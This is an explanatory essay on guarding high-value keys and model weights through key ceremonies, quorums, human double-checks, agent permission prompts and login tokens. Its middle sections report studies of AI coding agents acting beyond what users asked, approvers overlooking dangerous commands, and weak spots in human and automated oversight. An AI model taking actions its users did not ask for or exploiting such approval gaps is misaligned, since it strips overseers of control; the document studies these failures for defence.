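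The ceremony administrator leads the meeting from a detailed script. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns other people to control the safes, run the computers and witness the proceedings, and no one may be in the inner rooms without a witness. In an ICANN script from 2011, a safe controller shields the combination from the camera, opens the safe that holds the officers' cards, and signs a log with the time and reason. A witness initials the entry. Each officer then opens a small deposit box inside the safe, which requires both the officer's own key and one that the administrator carries. The officer reads aloud the serial number of the tamper-evident bag so that everyone can compare it with the number recorded when the bag was sealed.

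A different safe holds the HSM. Three officers insert their cards one at a time, and at least three must stay while the HSM is active. Staff sign the bundles, switch the HSM off and return everything to sealed bags and safes. The operator broadcasts the event and publishes the script, the audit footage and other records. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* covers the most recent ceremony, held in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, where staff signed Verisign's key for the first quarter of 2027.

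The officers' cards switch the HSM on for a session but do not refer to a particular bundle, so the officers do not exercise the judgment that human approval adds in the three-part scheme. The policy limits what the root key may sign, but once the HSM is on, it will sign what the connected computer sends it. The witnesses, the script and the public record are therefore needed to ensure that the computer sends the right data.

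The policy sets the PIN on every card to 11223344, much like the Air Force's eight zeros, and publishes it. Officers can't forget the PIN, and nobody treats it as a security check, so the protection depends on who can reach the cards.

A second group of seven people, the recovery key share holders, guards against the loss of the HSMs. The operator keeps backups of the root key at both sites, encrypted with a second key. The HSM splits this second key into seven shares by secret sharing, and any five of them can rebuild it. A thief would therefore need both a backup from the safe and five shares. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share.

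### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that they could not open one of the safes. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that the ceremony would be postponed and might move to Virginia. ICANN (2020) said the fault did not endanger the safe's contents and would not interrupt DNSSEC. The repair began that Friday morning. By Saturday afternoon, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported that the crew had opened the safe and was installing a new lock. The ceremony began about three days late.

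The delay did no harm because the previous ceremony had already signed the keys for the current quarter. Enough officers were available and the key was intact, but the equipment they needed was behind a broken lock. Calculations of how many people are likely to turn up therefore don't cover faults like the one in February.

Two months later, the pandemic made it impractical for the officers to travel to the April ceremony. The operator moved it from Culpeper to El Segundo, where its own staff were. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* records that four outside representatives sent their deposit box keys to staff members, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) reported that the operator had also considered drilling open three of the boxes. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three, so that the next ceremony could be held later.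 Face-to-face ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to a timeline on nog.fi, the site of a Finnish network operators' group.

Signing further ahead reduced the risk of lockout, but it also produced signatures for future quarters that would be valuable to a thief before they came into use. The 2025 policy allows signing further ahead only in an emergency, with the consent of Verisign and the executives of both organizations. The operator must hold back the later signatures until closer to when they are needed.

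At the April 2020 ceremony, the operator's employees held enough keys to form a quorum by themselves. They could also have formed one by drilling open the deposit boxes, since each site contains all the equipment needed to activate an HSM and the PIN is public. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now provides for sending keys by courier and for drilling the boxes on camera if officers cannot attend. The root's quorum is a physical barrier to outsiders, but it protects against the operator's own staff acting together mainly by making misuse visible.

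### Changing the root key in October 2026

On 11 October 2026 the operator replaced the root key, KSK-2017, with KSK-2024 as planned. It was only the second such change in the system's history. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated faults in the first days. An administrator of mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system reported that messages had stopped moving, and a user of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key.

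The operator had intended to change the key every three years but had last changed it in 2018. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and to a move to new HSMs, which required a new key. An earlier replacement, made in 2023, never entered service because its HSM model was reaching the end of its life, according to the same nog.fi timeline. The operator published the successor in January 2025, 21 months before using it, to give software time to add it to its trusted keys. More than 95 percent of the systems that report their status had added it before the switch. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

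Replacing a key limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but it may also cut off users whose systems still trust only the old key. Staff who remember this happening have a reason to postpone the next replacement.

### DigiNotar: an HSM that signed for an intruder

The Dutch company DigiNotar was a certificate authority. It signed certificates stating that a particular public key belonged to a particular website, and browsers trusted those certificates. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its web servers, and in July he began issuing false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, which exposed users' email to interception.

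The Dutch security firm Fox-IT published *Black Tulip*, its final report on the DigiNotar breach, in 2012. The report identified at least 531 false certificates and found that the intruder had compromised all the servers that managed certificate issuance. These servers were in a physically secure room, but the intruder could reach them over the network from DigiNotar's management systems. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's password gave access to all of them.

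DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, and staff needed smartcards to activate them. The company could not give Fox-IT records of when the cards were used, except that one card, for a payment company's certificates, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. Other keys must have been active, because the intruder used them to issue the false certificates. A certificate authority has an ordinary reason to leave keys active, because it must keep signing new lists of revoked certificates, and inserting a card for every list is tedious.

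An HSM with an active key cannot distinguish an intruder's requests from an employee's. Once an employee inserts the card, the HSM accepts requests from the certificate server. An intruder who has taken over that server can submit a certificate for google.com through the same software that employees use. The HSM signs it because the key is active and the server is permitted to request the operation. The intruder obtains the signature without the private key ever leaving the device.

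DigiNotar's card had become a check only on starting the machine, so an intruder who arrived later didn't have to pass it. The root ceremony avoids this by requiring the officers to be present whenever the HSM is on, and by switching it off afterward.

The HSMs limited the damage in one respect, because an intruder who can use a key but not copy it can no longer use it once he loses access. But he had tampered with the logs, which were on servers he controlled, so DigiNotar could not list every false certificate. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting the company, and a court declared it bankrupt in September 2011. An AI developer faces the same risk if its HSM decrypts weights for any request from an approved server. Activating the key once in the morning would authorize every request from that server for the rest of the day.

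### Microsoft's key from 2016

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and has linked to China read the email of senior US officials without their passwords. When a person logs in to an online service, the service issues a signed token, and other systems admit whoever presents it. The group had obtained a private key that signed tokens for Microsoft's consumer accounts, so it could make its own tokens.

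The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, found in its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that Microsoft should have retired the signing key, which it created in 2016, years before the intrusion. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. A separate flaw made the damage much worse by letting tokens signed with a consumer key open business and government email accounts.

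The intruders reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department noticed unusual access in its own logs and alerted Microsoft.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had been accidentally included in a file recording a crashed computer's memory, and that the group later found the file on an engineer's account. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. The board judged the intrusion preventable and criticized Microsoft for leaving its first explanation uncorrected for months.

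DigiNotar's intruder had to send every request to the company's own equipment. Storm-0558 had a copy of Microsoft's signing key, so it could make tokens on its own computers, where Microsoft could neither see nor stop it. Keeping a key in an HSM from its creation is meant to prevent this kind of copying.

Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, corrected the validation flaw and moved its consumer keys to the better-protected system it used for business accounts. In September 2024 it reported that its HSM service now generated, stored and automatically replaced the signing keys for both kinds of account. In April 2025 it said it had moved the consumer signing software into virtual machines whose memory the host computer cannot read, a step toward releasing keys only to attested software.

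A quorum of officers could not have approved the tokens, because Microsoft signs them automatically every time someone logs in. People can control rarer events, such as creating a key, making a backup of it or changing which software may use it. An intruder inside the signing software could still use the HSM to sign a token, which is the kind of attack that ruined DigiNotar. An AI developer can have people approve every export of weights, because exports are rare enough.

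### Three of seven or five of seven

Suppose seven people hold credentials. On any given occasion, an attacker controls each of them with probability 0.01, and each is absent with probability 0.1, all independently. Both rates are invented. To defeat a three-of-seven quorum, the attacker must control at least three holders. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so the chance of controlling exactly three is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0000336. Including the chances of controlling four or more, the total is about 0.000034.

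The owners are locked out if fewer than three holders appear, meaning at least five are absent. The chance of exactly five absences is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9². Adding the chances of six and seven absences brings the total to about 0.00018. The same method gives the other rows.

| Holders required | Chance that an attacker has enough | Chance that the owners are locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.068 | 0.0000001 |
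| 3 of 7 | 0.000034 | 0.00018 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00000034 | 0.0027 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000000002 | 0.026 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.52 |

Raising the threshold from three to five of seven makes compromise about 16,000 times less likely and lockout about 146 times more likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay would do. A team that meets weekly would be locked out more than once a year under five-of-seven and about once a century under three-of-seven. The root operator uses a threshold of three for the quarterly signing, which has to happen on time, and five for rebuilding the key that protects the backups, which it should hardly ever need to do. For an AI developer, the same reasoning favors a high threshold for exporting weights and a low one for an emergency shutdown.

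The very small figures in the table offer little reassurance, because real holders' absences are not independent. Under the table's assumptions, all seven would be absent together once in ten million occasions, but in 2020 the pandemic kept the root's officers at home at the same time. Strikes, storms and company retreats have the same effect on a smaller scale.

Shared causes matter even more for compromise. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event exposes every holder, such as a flaw in the smartcard model they all use. The chance of compromise is then at least 0.001, whether the threshold is three or five. For five-of-seven, that is nearly half a million times the figure in the table, and raising the threshold further would barely lower it.

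Choosing holders from different organizations, as the root operator does, removes some of these common causes, such as a shared employer who can order everyone to comply. The holders still use the same card design and the same building. A company removes very few common causes if it appoints seven of its own engineers and gives them identical laptops managed by one IT team. An attacker who takes over that team's management software may be able to act for all seven.

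## How reliable human approvers are: studies from 1983 to 2026

Seven approvers with separately managed devices can still make the same mistake because they influence one another. The second person to see a request usually knows that someone else has already looked at it, often hears that person's explanation first, and may be in a hurry for the same reason as the first. Researchers have measured how well second checkers perform in simulated cockpits, on hospital wards and, more recently, when approving the actions of AI agents.

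### From one missed error to two

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants need to estimate how often a second person will catch an error that the first has missed. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Guttmann and Swain, 1983) gives five formulas for this. Each uses *N*, the chance that the second person would miss an error when working alone, to calculate the chance that they miss it when the first person already has. Each formula assumes a different degree of dependence between the two. The table uses *N* = 0.05 for both people.

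| Dependence | Formula | Second person misses it, given that the first has | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.098 | 0.0049 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.19 | 0.0093 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.53 | 0.026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The formulas can be read as averages. Under low dependence, the second person goes along with the first in one case out of 20 and judges independently in the other 19. The second person goes along in one case out of seven under moderate dependence and in half of cases under high dependence.

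Even slight dependence therefore limits how reliable two careful people can be together. If each person missed only one error in 1,000, two independent people would both miss one in a million, but with low dependence they would both miss about 51 in a million, almost always because the second person went along with the first.

The fractions are round numbers that come from expert judgment, and analysts also use judgment to decide which level fits a particular pair of people. In 2021, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model based on how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts.

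The table's last column applies to honest mistakes. If the engineer requesting an export is dishonest, the column before it applies. With high dependence, her colleague would miss the problem slightly more than half the time.

### Two people watching one machine

Two people may also rely on the same automated aid. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's advice even though other information contradicts it.

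Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people resist this bias better than one. A report to NASA, Skitka's *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew simulated flights on a computer, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. The researchers had told everyone that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

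On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each one. Participants who received a lesson about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

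The students were not professionals. The second member of each pair could not press the buttons and also had multiplication problems to solve, so an approver with a veto and no other task might do better. Still, Skitka reports that a parallel study with real pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

In another of her experiments, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still raised the average score over all 100 events from about 84 to 89. Similarly, a developer that puts an automatic risk rating on each export request can expect the rating to help on most requests, but if it is wrong, the engineer and her colleague may both accept it.

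### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order and compares it with what the first nurse has prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by announcing the drug and the dose before asking for a signature.

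In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) report that observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0 percent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 percent), so an audit that counted signatures would have shown high compliance.

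The required double-checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these 416 doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. Perhaps nurses asked for a second opinion when something puzzled them, so the second nurse had a real question to answer. Or perhaps nurses who ask for help are more careful anyway. An observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

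Other research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

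The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies were lacking but defending the judicious use of independent checks. This is reasonable, since a review of mostly primed or unspecified checks provides little evidence about independent ones. But it also means that hospitals have used a great deal of nurses' time on double checks while rarely following the better, independent form.

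Even where double-checking works, the benefit may be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 without. At that rate, nurses must double-check about 1,160 medications to prevent one error. If each check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would take about 124 hours.

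The second signature may also mean different things to different people. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, found one where policy required the second person to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought they were confirming only the contents of the bag or syringe. An AI developer can create the same confusion if its export form has an "approve" button but doesn't state what the approver has checked.

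### Permission prompts

A nurse can compare a syringe with a written order, but someone who approves a computer's request often has only a line of text and has seen many similar lines that day. This problem predates AI agents. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that few people installing Android apps paid attention to the permissions they were granting. Attackers exploit the same inattention by sending someone login prompts until the person taps "approve".

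The best current figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before many of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of the permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97 percent. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

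Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts.

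The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an administrator would. Anthropic was also replacing manual prompts with an automated reviewer when it published the results, which gave it a reason to emphasize the weakness of manual prompts. Even so, this kind of approval could protect something valuable only if the result were wrong by a wide margin.

People do better in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually stopped 60 percent of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. They may have done better partly because the actions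 were familiar, such as spending money and deleting files, and the prompts described them in ordinary language.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to make an informed decision.

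Better displays do not always make approvers more accurate. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A developer that judged the new display by asking approvers whether they liked it could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had made exports safer.

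### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate of 97 percent can be consistent with careful review, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an administrator receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect approver refuses those 10 and approves 99 percent. An approver who catches harmful requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did refuses one or two of them and approves about 99.9 percent. The two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, although the second approver lets through almost nine in ten harmful requests.

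The rate can also make a poor approver look attentive. Someone who refuses 30 requests in 1,000 may be refusing harmless ones and approving harmful ones. To judge approvers, a company needs to know how many of the harmful requests they catch, which it can learn only if it knows which requests were harmful.

Anthropic has some evidence that its users can be critical. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe a goal in words. But users often reject a plan because they want something different, and a user with strong views on how a program should look may still overlook a dangerous command.

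The figures for experienced users are just as hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's article on an Anthropic study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This can work for programming, where a user can often undo a bad change, but interrupting an export of model weights is too late once the first copy has left.

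Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how 400 people's reviews of code written by AI agents changed over time on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

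Habituation would produce this result, but so would better code, since reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, and found that experience mattered more. But that separation is weak, because each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and half of them had done 17 reviews or fewer.

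Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. This makes it better evidence of inattention than the approval rates, including Anthropic's own.

### The case for a second person

Supporters of human approval can fairly object that these studies mostly measure how well people spot errors. Requiring approval may also deter some requests from being made at all.

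The first reason to think so is deterrence. An insider who needs approval must put her request in front of a colleague and leave a record with her name on it. She can't be sure what he will notice. A 14 percent chance of discovery is a poor barrier, but it might be enough to dissuade an employee who would lose her career if caught. It would do less to dissuade someone whom a foreign government had promised to protect. The experiments on prompts and double-checks can't measure this effect, because people who decide against a theft do not appear in the data. Deterrence will fade in an office where everyone can see that requests are approved within seconds.

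If an honest colleague would notice the problem, the insider has to recruit an accomplice and risks being reported. In a made-up example, 2 percent of her colleagues would join her, 50 percent would report her, and the rest would refuse and say nothing. She approaches them one at a time until someone joins or reports her. Silent refusals only delay the outcome, so her chance of success is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4 percent. If only 10 percent would report her, her chance rises to about 17 percent. A company can make collusion much harder by making approaches easy to report, even if its staff become no more honest.

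But an insider whose colleagues don't read requests doesn't need to recruit anyone. She can submit the export with a plausible explanation and, if a colleague refuses, call the request a mistake. The protection against collusion is limited by the approver's attention to ordinary requests, which the experiments measured and often found poor.

Accountability is supposed to improve that attention, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated airline-style cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterward, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Adding a name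 to an approval record probably helps investigators more than it changes how carefully approvers read.

The best argument for a human approver is that a person may know relevant facts that nobody has entered into the software, such as that the contract with a partner ended last week or that the engineer who supposedly filed the request is on a plane. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures and someone has to judge actions as they happen. Anthropic found that when its automated reviewer let a harmful action through, it had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user's instructions covered the action. The company concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step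 backward.

That concession applies to careful reviewers, and the studies found few of them among people answering frequent prompts. The evidence supports human approval for rare, consequential actions, under conditions that most people in these studies lacked.

### When a second person helps

Reviewers have limited attention, so a company may be safer if it asks them for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument for AI agents and reports that safety peaks when reviewers see only some of the risky actions. Suppose software ranks 500 actions a day by risk, and four of the five harmful ones are in the top 20. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones stops an average of 3.2 a day. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 20 percent of the harmful ones stops an average of one. If the software ranks badly and puts only one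 harmful action in the top 20, the first reviewer stops an average of 0.8 a day, slightly fewer than the tired one.

Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make human approvers reliable. In Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance for when the agent could act without asking, had to ask or must never act. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach these participants stopped was 20 percentage points lower than among those asked to approve every action. They had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved much of what the agent asked for.

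*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, so the survey doesn't show that more checking leads to fewer errors. Units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response.

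*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Requests to export model weights should rarely come near this limit, but the person who approves them may also approve dozens of routine requests a day and review both in the same way.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. Similarly, the colleague approving an export should look up the partner's contract and the approved destination himself before reading the engineer's explanation. He should also get the checkpoint's name and destination from the system that will carry out the export rather than from the request.

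According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A longer deadline gives approvers time to read a request but does not ensure that they read it. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they commented less. Much of the extra time probably passed while the work sat in a queue. A company should therefore record both how long a request waits and how long the approver has it open.

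The case for not penalizing refusals rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A wrong refusal annoys a colleague the same day, while nobody may ever notice a wrong approval. Suppose an approver thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a request is harmful. If she considers only her own interests, she will refuse it only if she expects a wrong approval to hurt her more than 99 times as much as a wrong refusal. Managers can reduce the penalty for refusing by treating a refusal as a request for more information, and by giving the requester no say over the approver's pay or promotion.

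**Planted test requests.** A company can measure how many harmful requests its approvers catch by submitting some itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this, and hospitals do something similar in training. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants detected or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but completed only one of the seven steps in a double-check, and a record of signatures would have shown neither result.

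Testing approvers is slow when real requests are rare. An approver who catches 20 planted requests in a row might still miss up to about 14 percent of them in the long run (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, so someone with that miss rate would have a 5 percent chance of catching 20 in a row). Ruling out a miss rate above 5 percent takes about 60 successes in a row. If a company exports weights once a month, it could collect that many within a year or two only if most of the requests its approvers see are tests. An approver who knows that most requests are planted also has a reason to read each one. The tests must resemble real attacks closely enough that approvers can't recognize them by their style, and they must be harmless if approved. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command existed only as text on the tester's screen, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

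## Physical login tokens from 2011 to 2026

Even a colleague who reads an export request carefully relies on the login system for evidence that the engineer filed it. The company relies on the same system for evidence that the colleague, not someone using his account, approved it. Attackers have defeated several kinds of login token since 2011, and each replacement has blocked only some methods of attack.

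### The seeds stolen from RSA

SecurID, a product of the US company RSA, was the best-known login token in 2011. It was a small device whose screen showed a number that kept changing. To log in, an employee typed a PIN and the current number. SecurID had more than 40 million users, according to course slides from Boston University.

Each token contained a secret number called a seed, and the employer's server held a copy. Both calculated the code as *H*(seed, time, serial number), so they got the same result at the same moment. *H* is a one-way function, so someone who saw a code couldn't work backward to the seed. But anyone with the seed and serial number could calculate every future code, and RSA kept its own record of the seeds.

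On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID. In a statement quoted in Redmond Magazine's *RSA Tokens Used in Hack* (2011), it said the intruders could not succeed without further information that only its customers held. A thief with a list of seeds still needs a username and a PIN, and has to find out which employee has which token. Researchers believed that the attackers got what they needed from Lockheed Martin, a US weapons maker, by recording a username, a PIN and several codes as they were typed on a computer used for remote logins.

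A few codes are enough to identify the seed. The thief calculates what every stolen seed would have shown when the employee typed the first code, and keeps the seeds that match. With 40 million seeds and six-digit codes, about 40 wrong seeds would match by chance. A second code would almost certainly eliminate all 40, since each has a one-in-a-million chance of matching again. (The 40 million is an assumption. In June 2011 RSA had still not explained exactly what the intruders took, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.)

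That month RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen data against Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace high-risk customers' tokens (Route Fifty, *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack*, 2011). Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens. An employee could have lost control of her account even though she still had her token.

One-time codes have a second weakness, regardless of who manufactures the token. A fake login page can relay them to the real server, because the calculation of a code doesn't depend on the website where the employee types it. Real servers accept each code only once, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker's copy is the only one that arrives.

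### Prompts that people approve to make them stop

Many companies replaced codes with a prompt on the employee's phone. After someone enters the correct password, the phone shows a login request, and the employee taps "approve" to allow it. This saves typing, but an attacker who has the password can trigger the prompt as often as they like.

In September 2022 an attacker did this to a contractor for Uber, the ride-hailing company. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals after malware infected the contractor's own device. He tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent a prompt to the contractor, who at first did not approve but eventually accepted one. The attacker then used that account to reach several others, which gave him elevated permissions in Uber's email and messaging tools. He downloaded internal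 messages and some invoice data, and announced himself to the whole company on its chat system. Uber was still investigating when it published this account, but had found no sign that he had reached customers' data or the systems behind its apps.

Other users make the same mistake as the contractor. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1 percent of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker who has 100 stolen passwords and sends one prompt to each owner has a 63 percent chance that at least one of them accepts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63). An attacker can also prompt one person repeatedly, as Uber's attacker did. The chance that this works can't be calculated from the 1 percent figure, because some people become suspicious after several prompts and others accept to make the prompts stop.

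Each prompt the contractor refused was also evidence that someone else had the password. Weinert, who directed identity security at Microsoft, recommended that companies automatically change the password when a risky login fails at the prompt, so that the attacker can't send more prompts. Similarly, a colleague who refuses an export request and then hears that the engineer never filed it has learned that someone else controls the engineer's account.

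Microsoft's main remedy was number matching. The login page shows a two-digit number, and the employee has to type it into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can no longer approve the request out of irritation. Weinert wrote that number matching, together with a display of the login's location and the app being accessed, eliminated fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customers. He gave no figures, and Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the mechanism makes a large effect plausible. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for all push notifications in its app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

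Number matching gives little protection against a false login page. The attacker's server enters the victim's password on the real site, receives the number and displays it on the false page. The victim, who thinks she is logging in, types the number into her phone. An attacker can also phone her, claim to be from the IT department and read the number out. Number matching is better than a tap because it shows that the person with the phone has learned the number, but it doesn't establish where she got it.

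NIST's 2025 guidelines no longer allow prompts that only ask people to compare two numbers and approve, because people approve without comparing. The user must instead transfer a secret of at least six digits from one device to the other, so the two-digit number that Weinert described would be too short. NIST also doesn't allow a short list of numbers to choose from, since a user might guess the right one.

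### How a security key detects a false site

Security keys use the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards. The engineer first registers her device with the company's login site. The device creates a private key and a public key for that site alone, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the server. A thief who copies the server's records gets only public keys, which cannot be used to log in, so a theft like the one at RSA would not expose her account.

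Later logins use the usual exchange of challenge and signature, but add the site's name:

1. The browser passes the server's challenge to the security key, along with the domain name of the site it is connected to.
2. The security key looks for a private key that it created for that name.
3. The device signs the challenge together with the site's name and a note of whether the engineer touched it and entered a PIN.
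4. The server checks the signature and the challenge, and checks that the name is its own.

Suppose an attacker lures her from the real site, login.example.com, to login-example.com. With a one-time code, she would have to notice the hyphen herself. With the device, the browser passes on the name of the site it is actually connected to, and at step 2 the device finds no private key for that name, so it cannot sign. If the false site requests a signature meant for the real one, the browser blocks the request, because a site may request signatures only for its own domain. Even if the attacker persuaded her to register her device with the false site, the resulting signature would come from a different private key and fail at step 4.

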